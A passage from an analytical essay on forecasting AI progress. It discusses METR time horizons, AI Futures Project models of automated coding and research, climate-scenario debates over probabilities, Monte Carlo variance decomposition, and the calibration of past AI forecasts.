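
The forecast date for the nearest milestone doesn't change, because models reach it before the slowdown starts. Disagreement about investment in 2028 therefore has little effect on forecasts of 2027 but a large effect on forecasts of 2030. If the growth of computing power halved in November 2026 instead, even the nearest milestone would slip to June 2028.

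A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, gives a reason to doubt the rule. Horizons began doubling faster in 2024 because companies had found a way to get more from the same computing power, mainly through reinforcement learning. Their spending on computing power was not growing any faster than before. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a larger share of the computing budget. METR's 3.6-month doubling time shows no sign of that so far. If companies keep finding such methods, halving the growth of computing power will cause less delay than the table suggests. The table's columns reflect different choices, but this structural uncertainty affects all of them.

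### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

The table doesn't include a probability for each column, and climate researchers have argued for a quarter of a century about whether a table like this should. In 2000, the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and declined to assign probabilities to any of them. As the IPCC's *2.2 Scenarios* explains, the scenarios also left out new policies to reduce emissions, much as Lifland and colleagues leave out a slowdown.

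The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 to leaving the scenarios without probabilities. According to the IPCC's (2007) summary of his side, if experts don't estimate the probabilities, policymakers inevitably will, without the techniques experts have for controlling well-known biases. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely.

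*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) describes climate policy as a case of *deep uncertainty*, in which people don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or how to value the outcomes. Experts' probabilities may then be inaccurate, and policymakers will tend to believe the experts whose numbers suit their own values. The social forces behind emissions also depend on one another and change over time, so past frequencies are a poor guide.

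Lempert and colleagues accept probabilities as a way of organising an argument, but object to treating them as facts about the future. In the example above, the event is more likely than not only if the chance of a slowdown is below 20%. To use that threshold, a reader only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 20%, not estimate it exactly.

Scenarios without probabilities don't help everyone. The EDHEC Climate Institute (2025) points out that investors need probabilities because they price an asset by averaging over its possible outcomes. Ordinary financial scenarios often lack probabilities too, but investors can use decades or even centuries of data to judge how extreme those scenarios are. They have no such record for climate change, and the same is true of advanced AI.

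A set of scenarios without probabilities can also go out of date without anyone noticing. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compared widely used climate scenarios with probabilistic models and found that the one with the highest emissions, SSP5-8.5, was unlikely for the second half of the century. Someone who gave every scenario equal attention would have given that one too much. Relative likelihoods may therefore be worth estimating even when nobody can defend a precise number.

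Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, see room for a compromise that combines scenarios with conditional probabilities. Researchers could leave the choice between scenarios open and estimate probabilities within each. Lifland and colleagues do something similar. They give a full distribution of dates for a world without a slowdown, but they don't publish a matching one for a world with a slowdown.

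On AI, Sarma and colleagues come closer to Grubler and Nakicenovic, advising governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios and not to optimise plans around a single date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, without waiting for agreement on the odds. Sarma and colleagues want governments to pick AI scenarios in the same way, choosing ones that are plausible, would have serious consequences and lack adequate preparation. This only partly answers Schneider. Calling a scenario "plausible" is already a rough judgement of its probability, and a government with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on each. But a rough judgement is easier to defend than a precise one, and it may be enough for deciding whether to draw up a plan at all.

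### Official scenarios for AI up to 2030

Governments and international bodies have mostly followed the IPCC's original approach. Hobbs and colleagues drew on published research, trends and interviews with nine experts to write four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, the 50% horizon for software tasks levels off at four hours, twice its value when they wrote. If it slows, each doubling takes 30% longer and the horizon reaches two days by mid-2030. If it continues, AI can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

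They assign no probabilities because they consider the future too uncertain, and they warn that the four scenarios don't cover every possibility. For example, progress could be rapid until 2027 and then stop. The experts they interviewed expected outcomes within the two middle scenarios, but all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

METR's 27-hour horizon is already almost seven times the stalled scenario's figure for 2030, and more than half of the slower scenario's two days, even if a day there means 24 hours. Hobbs and colleagues couldn't have known this because they used information only up to October 2025, but after another year of evidence the four scenarios are no longer equally plausible. Progress could still plateau by 2030, but at a higher level than in the stalled scenario.

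The OECD scenarios also mix technical causes with human choices. Progress might stall because current methods reach their limits, but Hobbs and colleagues say that public caution, government policy or a collapse in investment could also stall it. The difference matters to a government, which can't legislate away a technical limit but would itself be responsible for a stall caused by its policy.

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five scenarios by whether technical progress has slowed, continued or taken off, and treats adoption, security, job losses and cooperation between countries as further uncertainties. The five scenarios leave out most combinations, since three technical paths with only two possible outcomes for each of the other four uncertainties would give 48 scenarios. An earlier edition, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, says its scenarios "are not predictions" and are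 meant to help policymakers find plans that would work in a range of futures.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence by an international group of experts, covers a similar range. According to a summary of the same name by Australia's Department of Industry, the report allows for AI progress slowing, plateauing or continuing by 2030, and makes no specific policy recommendations. Hobbs and colleagues thank the report's writing team for its input, so the similarity between the two sets of scenarios is weak evidence that either is well chosen.

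### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast is *reflexive* if publishing it changes the chance that it comes true. Sarma and colleagues give Moore's law as an example. Gordon Moore had observed how quickly chips were improving, but the semiconductor industry adopted the trend as a target, and companies knew they would fall behind if they missed it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Optimistic AI forecasts could work the same way by attracting money and talent. Lifland and colleagues hope their 2027 forecast will have the opposite effect and lead to a pause.

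When a forecast can influence its own outcome, it is hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of arriving on time if companies invest in it and a 20% chance if they don't, and they invest only when a respected forecaster puts the chance above 50%. The forecaster could then say either 80% or 20% and be accurate, so even a perfect track record would not show that the forecaster understood the technology.

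A forecast that serves as a warning may undermine itself. Take the event that has a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and suppose that the chance of a slowdown equals the probability the forecaster publishes. Publishing 60% lowers the true chance to 30%. The only forecast that stays accurate after publication is 40%, because it leads to a 40% chance of a slowdown, which makes the event 40% likely. Finding that number requires knowing how people will react, which Dessai and Hulme consider largely impossible to predict.

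Forecasts conditional on no government intervention avoid part of the problem, since they are void if governments intervene. But the remaining cases are not a fair sample. Suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that without intervention the event happens by the deadline in 80% of the fast cases and 20% of the slow ones. The right forecast for a world without intervention is 50%. If governments intervene in three-quarters of the fast cases and none of the slow ones, only one in five of the remaining cases is fast, and the event happens in 32% of them. The forecast will look too high, even though it was right about what would have happened if governments had never intervened.

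Forecasters can help by publishing the rule that connects the choice to the outcome, along with the date. Whitfill and colleagues offer a web app that turns any path of computing power into a path for METR's horizon. In 2030, someone could enter the computing power that companies actually used and check whether the rule gave the right horizon. This would test the model separately from the guess about investment, but it would miss any effect of a slowdown that didn't change computing power.

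### How much of AI's effect on AI research is a choice

AI that speeds up AI research is the hardest case to classify. The systems' usefulness to researchers is a fact about the technology, but a company chooses how many of them to put to work on research, how much computing power to take from paying customers to run them, and whether a person must approve each experiment. A factor can be treated as part of the scenario if the same people, with the same technology, could change it next month by deciding differently.

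Whitfill and colleagues sketch an extension of their model that makes the distinction concrete. Research now needs labour as well as computing power, and $\alpha$ is the weight of labour. If $g_L$ is the growth rate of labour, the horizon grows at the rate

$$g_Y = \gamma\left[\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}(1-\alpha)\right) g + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\alpha\, g_L\right]$$

For illustration, set $\lambda/\beta$ to 1 and $\alpha$ to one half, so that the bracket becomes $1.5g + 0.5g_L$. Suppose labour and computing power used to grow at the same rate, and the growth rate of computing power now halves. If the growth rate of labour halves too, the doubling time rises from 3.6 to 7.2 months, as in the simpler model. If labour keeps growing at its old rate, the doubling time rises to 5.8 months. If companies use AI to make the effective supply of labour grow three times as fast as before, the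 doubling time falls to 3.2 months, so progress speeds up despite the shortage of chips.

In this model, nobody can choose $\alpha$, and uncertainty about it is structural because setting it to zero turns the model into the one in which labour doesn't matter. The growth of labour, however, is partly a choice. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI at Anthropic depends both on how good the AI models are and on how heavily the company has decided to use them. A rule requiring human approval for every experiment could reduce the speed-up without making the AI models worse.

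Measuring how much of their research companies have automated doesn't separate the two either. Sarma and colleagues note that companies may need increasing automation just to maintain the present pace.

The structural question also determines which choices matter. If research depends mainly on computing power, a government can slow progress by limiting the supply of chips. If AI systems can find better algorithms with the chips that companies already own, the government would also have to restrict how companies use those chips.

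## Combining the three kinds of uncertainty in one projection

A single projection can cover all three kinds of uncertainty if the forecaster nests them. The parameters have to come last because each model has its own. A quadratic trend, for instance, has a number for its curvature, and a linear trend doesn't. Forecasters do the nesting with a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random:

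1. Fix a scenario, for example that computing power keeps growing at its present rate.
2. Draw a model structure from a list, with a probability equal to the weight the forecaster gives it.
3. Draw that structure's parameters from their joint distribution.
4. Run the model and record the date on which it crosses the threshold, or that it never does.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times, then start again with the next scenario.

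The *law of total variance* splits the spread of the recorded dates $T$ into one part for each layer. With $S$ for the scenario and $M$ for the model structure,

$$\operatorname{Var}(T) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_S\big(E[T\mid S]\big)}_{\text{scenario}} + \underbrace{E_S\big[\operatorname{Var}_M(E[T\mid S,M])\big]}_{\text{structure}} + \underbrace{E_{S,M}\big[\operatorname{Var}(T\mid S,M)\big]}_{\text{parameters}}$$

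The scenario part is the variance of the scenarios' average dates. The structure part is the variance of the models' average dates within a scenario, averaged over scenarios. The parameter part is the variance within one model, averaged over models and scenarios.

### How much of the spread comes from structure

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* provides enough crossing dates for a worked example. Moss gives no scenarios, so the example combines only two of the three kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the linear, power-law and quadratic trends each get a weight of one third. If the dates are roughly normally distributed, each trend's 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so dividing its width by 3.92 and squaring the result gives the variance within that trend.

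| Trend | Mean date, one month | Interval width | Variance | Mean date, 125 years | Interval width | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | 14 months | 12.8 | July 2032 | 28 months | 51.0 |
| Power law | January 2028 | 20 months | 26.0 | June 2030 | 49 months | 156.3 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | 19 months | 23.5 | December 2029 | 44 months | 126.0 |

For the one-month horizon, the variances within the trends average 20.8 (in months squared). That is the parameter part. The mean dates fall 10, 2 and 0 months after November 2027, and their average is 4 months after it. The structure part is the average squared distance from that average:

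$$\frac{(10-4)^2 + (2-4)^2 + (0-4)^2}{3} = \frac{36+4+16}{3} = 18.7$$

Structure therefore accounts for 18.7 of the total variance of 39.4, or 47%. For the 125-year horizon, the mean dates fall 31, 6 and 0 months after December 2029. Structure then contributes 180.2 to the variance and parameters contribute 111.1, so structure's share rises to 62%. The overall standard deviation is 17 months, compared with 10.5 from parameter uncertainty alone.

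These shares depend on which trends are on the list. Moss considers a forecaster who believes in faster-than-exponential growth and splits the weight evenly between the quadratic and the power law. For that forecaster, the structure part at 125 years is only 9 and the parameter part is 141, so structure accounts for 6% of the variance. Structure's share is small because the forecaster left out the linear trend, which differs from the other two, and not because of any new evidence about the shape of the trend. Keeping all three curves but putting 80% of the weight on the linear trend and 10% on each of the others leaves structure's share at 65%, about the same as with the original weights, but moves the mean date from December 2030 to January 2032.

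Adding the scenario layer requires a probability for each scenario, which many forecasters would rather not give. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 30% chance to the growth of computing power halving in January 2028, and assumes that this would double any waiting time remaining at that point, as in Whitfill and colleagues' rule. The standard deviation for the 125-year horizon then rises from 17 to 29 months. With scenario as the outermost layer, scenario accounts for 32% of the variance, structure for 42% and parameters for 26%. With structure outermost, scenario and structure account for 37% each. The shares change because the slowdown also widens the gaps between the trends, and the formula assigns this joint effect to whichever of the two layers is further in. The percentages are useful for deciding what to investigate first, but small differences between them mean little.

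### Runs that never cross the threshold

Moss's fourth curve, the saturating trend, almost never reaches either threshold. A run that never crosses a threshold has no crossing date. If the simulation treats that date as infinite, the mean date is also infinite and the variance is undefined.

Simulation software can hide this problem because it has to stop at some final year, and it may record that year as the crossing date for runs that have not crossed. With equal weight on all four trends and a saturating trend that never crosses, the standard deviation for the 125-year horizon is about 9 years if the simulation stops at the end of 2050 and 30 years if it stops at the end of 2100. Dropping the runs that never cross brings back the three-trend result, but that result applies only if the crossing happens.

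The forecaster should therefore report the chance of never crossing separately, about 25% in this example, and then give the distribution of dates for the other runs. Percentiles of the whole sample also work if "never" counts as later than every date. With normal distributions for the three trends that cross, the median for the 125-year horizon is November 2030 without the saturating trend. Including that trend moves the median to about October 2031 and makes every percentile above the 75th "never". The forecaster could instead give the probability of crossing by a given year, which is defined for all four curves.

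### Where the weights come from

Equal weighting is a convention, and its result depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. If the list has one linear trend and two accelerating ones, equal weighting gives acceleration two-thirds of the weight before anyone has considered the evidence.

Forecasters can also weight each model by how well it predicts data left out of the fit. This can produce far more confidence than the data justify, even though it looks more objective. Moss's predictive scores are in units of log probability, so weights proportional to predictive probability would favour a curve that is 6 points ahead by about 400 to 1. With the older AI systems included, the largest gap is 3 points, or 20 to 1, but Moss treats both gaps as ties.

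Forecasters then have to weight the models by judgement, but they can at least state their reasons and show the results under several sets of weights. They also need to mix the models' simulated dates instead of averaging their central dates and interval widths. Averaging would give a single moderate trend with a moderate range, and the variance due to model structure would disappear.

### Linked inputs and shared flaws

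Most simulations draw their inputs independently, so the resulting range is too narrow if the errors tend to go the same way and too wide if they tend to offset each other. The same is true of several biases in one test score.

Drawing inputs independently does little harm in Tadepalli's simulation, which tests whether AI research could keep accelerating itself without more chips or researchers. In his model, this requires two ratios to exceed 1. One measures the returns to capability and the other the returns to efficiency, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power can do. He draws six inputs independently because they come from unrelated data, and repeats this 200,000 times. The growth of research staff is in the denominator of both ratios, so a draw with slow growth raises both. The capability ratio exceeds 1 in 85% of draws and the efficiency ratio in 56%. Both exceed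 1 in 49% of draws, compared with 48% if the ratios were unrelated.

The same simulation shows why running a model once with central values isn't enough. With every input at its baseline, the ratios are 3.45 and 1.07, so the acceleration happens. But the ranges for two of the inputs extend much further below the baseline than above it, and the median capability ratio across the draws is only 2.01.

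Tadepalli also calculates how much of the variance in the outcome would disappear if each input alone were known exactly. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% and the other five inputs together for 24%. The rest comes from interactions between inputs. The share for the growth of METR's time horizon, one of the best-measured inputs, rounds to zero, so testing more models on the same tasks would hardly reduce the uncertainty. The 49% is the share of draws that led to a self-sustaining acceleration, using ranges he chose to span the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of one.

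This kind of simulation can't detect a flaw that all its models share. All of Moss's trends treat the human times as known. If those times are too long by a factor of 2.3, the linear trend's crossing dates are about five months too early, and the other trends' dates are also too early. Comparing the trends doesn't reveal this error, so the forecaster has to add it by hand, drawing it once per run and applying it to whichever trend the run uses. If an error of that size is one standard deviation and shifts all the trends by five months, the standard deviation for the one-month horizon rises from 6.3 to about 8 months.

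### The 2025 model and its critic

The AI Futures Project has published the best-documented attempt at a full projection, and its first version shows how much a simulation can hide. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimated when a company would have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that does coding work at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer. One method extended METR's trend to a threshold that each forecaster chose. The forecasters gave about 40% weight to exponential growth and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

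In 2025, a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym examined the code and published a long critique, mainly of the accelerating curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, however short the horizon is at the start. Changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still gave a most likely date of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Extending the horizon from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes 36 doublings, which last 44 months on this curve, and the infinitely many doublings after that take one month. The simulation nevertheless treated both the 10% and the starting horizon as exactly known.

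The critic also ran the model backwards and found that the model's formula for AI's help with research implied that progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated the effect of AI tools at 3 to 30%. In the other method, the write-up fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. A graph that the team had shared as a picture of the forecast didn't come from the model. The critic also fitted another accelerating curve to METR's data about equally well. It gave a horizon of a few months in 2030, when the AI 2027 type of curve was already infinite.

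Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, conceded that the graph was unrepresentative and withdrew one of the arguments for acceleration. The group paid the critic a $500 bounty. Lifland did not concede the main point, however. He argued that forecasters have to include important influences even when they have no data on them, and should adjust a fitted curve when they know something the data don't show. He considered the model the least bad one available. He added that even without any built-in acceleration of the trend, it gave more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders arriving by the end of 2027.

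Lifland is right that leaving out an influence means assuming it is zero, which is also a guess. That doesn't justify fixing an uncertain number at 10%, and he later gave it a range. The group's rebuild of the model supported the critic's more general suspicion that the structure was fragile.

The AI Futures Project released its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. With Lifland's central inputs, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth accelerated and September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model predicted December 2031. Of the five years between January 2027 and December 2031, about one came from new parameter values and another from slower projected growth in computing power and staff, which is partly a scenario assumption. The other three came from structural changes. The old model had ignored the computing power that experiments need. The group had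 also unknowingly assumed that software progress never gets harder, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help before the milestone. The old model's stated range did not account for any of these errors.

### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

In the new model's three stages, AI systems first automate coding, then acquire *research taste* (skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments), and finally improve themselves without human researchers. AI Futures Project says only some of the model's inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The simulation links some of these inputs, such as how quickly coding ability and research taste improve. As a result, runs that reach the superhuman coder early also tend to accelerate strongly afterwards. Later doublings of AI's contribution to research shorten at least as fast as in the old model in 17% of all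 runs, but in 35% of runs that reach the superhuman coder in 2027. Drawing the inputs independently would miss part of this relationship.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, which the model has to place at some level of effective compute. Until August 2026, the group did this by extending METR's time horizon. Lifland and colleagues list two serious weaknesses in that method: nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree strongly about whether the horizon's growth will accelerate. In December 2025, switching from accelerating to exponential growth delayed Kokotajlo's date by five years, to 2034. Exponential growth with a doubling time of about four months still gave 2030.

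The required horizon is just as much a judgement call. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought its forecasts forward by one to two years. The authors had evidence from new models and an enlarged METR suite, and they shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. But Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

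The August update added two more methods, one of which uses revenue. A leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the index is rising by about 15 points a year. The update extends this relationship and includes a guess of how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. It projects that revenue growth will slow from tenfold to between five- and sevenfold a year, so each tenfold increase would take 14 to 17 months instead of 12. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

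The other new method uses coding uplift, and Lifland and colleagues give it the most weight. They think an Automated Coder's uplift is easier to guess than its time horizon or the revenue it would bring, and that growth in the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) is closer to exponential than growth in the horizon. However, uplift is much harder to measure. The simulation draws from all three methods in proportion to each author's weights.

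### The uplift method with three inputs

A simple version of the uplift method fits in one line. If the present uplift is $U_0$, the Automated Coder's is $U^*$, and the gain doubles every $D$ months, the wait is

$$D\,\log_2\left(\frac{U^*-1}{U_0-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's central inputs in August were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from the update's publication on 16 August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The table shows the result of changing one input at a time.

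| Input changed | From | To | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present uplift | 2 | 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift | 2 | 1.5 | October 2028 |
| Present uplift | 2 | 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time | 5 months | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time | 5 months | 7 months | February 2029 |
| Uplift needed | 20 | 10 | December 2027 |
| Uplift needed | 20 | 32 | September 2028 |

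The uplift needed matters least, although it is the hardest to observe. The full model implies a value of 32, but the authors use 20 because they think the model leaves out less efficient ways of using AI for coding. A reader of the August post objected that no speed-up shows that AI can work without people. If an AI makes engineers 20 times as fast but achieves nothing alone, the company still needs the engineers. The full model partly addresses this objection because it defines the Automated Coder by what AI can do alone and infers the uplift from that. The simple version assumes that AI reaches the required uplift at the same point as it becomes able to work alone.

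Lowering the present uplift from 2 to 1.5 adds one doubling. Lowering it to 1.04, the lower result of METR's second developer trial, makes the wait more than twice as long as it is at 2.

Sampling these inputs independently would be a mistake, because the same surveys of Anthropic's staff are used to estimate both the present uplift and the doubling time. According to a footnote from the AI Futures Project, the first survey's figure of 1.25 was a median among heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the later survey's figure of 4 was a geometric mean, so part of the increase may come from the change of method.

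If the later figure should have been 2, the present gain is 1 instead of 3, and the gain has doubled every 3.5 months instead of every 2. With the raw survey figures, the wait for an uplift of 20 then rises from 5 months to 15. A simulation that changed the present uplift but not the doubling time would raise the wait only to 8 months, about a third of the full effect.

### Three authors with one model

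The full model usually gives earlier dates than the simple formula because the gain doubles faster as AI takes over more of the work. Each author then adjusts the model's output for what it leaves out. The chart in the August update by Lifland and colleagues shows these results for the Automated Coder:

| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
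| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The authors nearly agree on how soon the Automated Coder could arrive, with 10th percentiles five months apart, but their estimates of how late it could arrive differ by more than 40 years. Averaging their probabilities gives about a two-in-three chance that it arrives by January 2030.

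Much of the difference comes from how far each trusts the model. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, mainly to allow for unknown problems and the possibility that slow progress in making AI reliable and aligned would hold back coding. Lifland also moves his dates later, both to allow for unknown errors and because a shortage of training data could slow progress more than the model assumes. He made a similar adjustment to the 2025 model's output of December 2028, and now thinks his own median of 2030 was the better forecast. These adjustments are informal estimates of structural uncertainty, which a simulation could not have produced.

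Kokotajlo, by contrast, became slightly more confident, because the three methods for dating the Automated Coder's arrival gave him almost the same answer. He also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario, in which the Automated Coder arrives at the start of 2027. If events have moved at 75% of the scenario's speed since April 2025, the scenario's 21 months from then to the Automated Coder take 28, and it arrives in August 2027. At 60%, it arrives in early 2028.

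This agreement is weaker evidence the more assumptions the methods share, because forecasts with correlated errors, like repeated runs on one task, add less information than independent ones. Averaging three independent forecasts reduces the standard deviation of the error by 42%, but the reduction is only 7% if the correlation between any two errors is 0.8. The AI Futures methods share a model of computing power and research, and one person chose the inputs for all three. The authors admit that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs. AI Futures Project discloses that Lifland did see the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. The agreement therefore justifies only a little more confidence.

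### Filtering the simulations in November

Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic gave a result that was unlikely under the model. METR measured a 1.9-fold speed-up, and the authors attribute 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI, which gives an AI speed-up of about 1.7-fold. Even under Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance. In August, the authors had judged that progress was moving at 70 to 90% of the speed of AI 2027. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, their reconstruction of that scenario reaches a 1.7-fold speed-up only around April 2027, so by this measure actual progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

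Lifland and colleagues responded by filtering. They left the model and its input distributions as they were, but kept only the simulated paths that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. If $\theta$ stands for all of a run's inputs, this changes their distribution to

$$P(\theta \mid \text{match}) = \frac{P(\theta)}{P(\text{match})} \quad \text{for runs that match, and 0 for all others}$$

Among the remaining runs, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When the authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growth from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November is slower than in a typical run that matches only the November figure.

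Filtering can correct bad parameter values. Because it accepts or rejects whole runs, it also keeps the links between inputs. It updates parts of the model that nobody has measured, too. In the median surviving run, for instance, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. But the sample would be small, since fewer than 400 of the 10,000 runs would reach the speed-up, and the forecast would depend on how the authors had set the extreme ends of the input distributions, which they probably considered less carefully than the middle.

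Filtering the runs can't correct errors in the model's structure. For example, the model assumes that training data improves at the same pace as algorithms, so none of the runs includes the possibility that a one-off improvement in data caused part of the acceleration. The runs that pass the filter match the acceleration because their inputs make automation unusually powerful, and they project that effect into 2027.

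A surprise of this size should also reduce trust in the model itself. Suppose a forecaster had given the model a weight of 80% and an alternative 20%, and the model had put the chance of the speed-up at 4% while the alternative had put it at 20%. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.032 for the model and 0.04 for the alternative, so the alternative should now get 56% of the weight. Filtering the runs of a single model leaves its weight at 100%, however badly it predicted the speed-up.

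The filter also treats 1.7 as an exact measurement. Even if the guessed 80% share is right, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up implies a range of 1.2 to 2.6 for AI's part.

A less strict filter would keep every run and weight it by how well it fits METR's estimate, allowing for error in that estimate. Suppose the model's median had been 1.3, with a 4% chance of at least 1.7, and that METR's range of 1.2 to 2.6 is a 95% range. Assuming normal distributions on a logarithmic scale, the combined estimate is a speed-up of about 1.45, which would give dates later than February 2027. This calculation relies on the August model, though, and someone who thinks the surprise discredited that model should stay closer to 1.7.

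The authors also used other estimates alongside the filtered model. One simple method extrapolated Anthropic's published figures on how much of its research work is automated, and gave late 2027. Another extrapolated the growth in uplift per point of the capabilities index, and gave July or December 2027, depending on when the speed-up began. An estimate based on the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff gave mid-2028. From these results and the filtered model, all the authors concluded that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

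The results span about 16 months, but that range understates the total uncertainty. Several of the methods draw on Anthropic's data or on METR's assessment of the company, so an error in that evidence would move their dates in the same direction.

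## How past forecasts and their stated ranges have fared

The AI Futures Project's model badly missed the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic in November 2026, but one miss can't show that a forecaster's ranges are too narrow. Even well-calibrated 90% ranges should miss about one outcome in ten. Judging the ranges requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of such forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

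### Coverage, calibration and scoring rules

*Coverage* is the share of stated ranges that contain the outcome. If a forecaster gives ten 80% ranges and six contain the outcome, coverage is 60%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would score 60% or lower 12% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence of poor calibration. With 64 independent outcomes, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/64}$, or 5 percentage points, which is just small enough to tell 80% coverage from 70%.

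*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each, about seven should happen. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% rate of full hits doesn't test calibration on its own, because it would be excellent if the forecasters thought each prediction had an even chance but badly overconfident if they thought each was 90% likely.

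A forecaster can also be well calibrated but uninformative, for instance by giving every event the same long-run average probability. A *proper scoring rule* rewards informative forecasts, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The *Brier score*, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so has an expected score of $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. Saying 50% would give 0.25, and saying 100% would give 0.30.

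For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $x$ with probability $1-\alpha$, the *interval score* adds a penalty for missing to the width of the range:

$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-x,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(x-u,\,0)$$

The score for an 80% range is its width plus ten points for each point by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a range of 30% to 50% for a benchmark result, and another gives 10% to 90%. If the result is 41%, they score 20 and 80. The narrow range scores worse only if the result misses it by more than 6 points.

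### Nine hundred ranges for seven outcomes

The best public data on how often forecasters' stated ranges contain the actual outcome come from a survey by the AI Digest, a newsletter. In the survey, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and many also gave 80% ranges. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained it |
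|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
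| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73.0% |

Of the 906 ranges, 77.5% contained the actual outcome, close to the 80% that respondents were aiming for. But everyone who answered the same question was forecasting the same outcome, so the survey tested these forecasters on only seven outcomes.

An accurate median did not guarantee good coverage. The median FrontierMath forecast was within a point of the result, but almost a quarter of the ranges did not contain it. The median SWE-bench Verified forecast was 7 points too high, but its ranges had the best coverage of all seven.

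The largest errors were in the revenue forecasts. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, as such forecasts often do, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Correcting it would not have closed the gap, since tripling $6.4 billion gives only about $19 billion.

These respondents were not typical, since most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or X posts, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts were good overall, but even this group underestimated revenue by half.

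### Who expected too little

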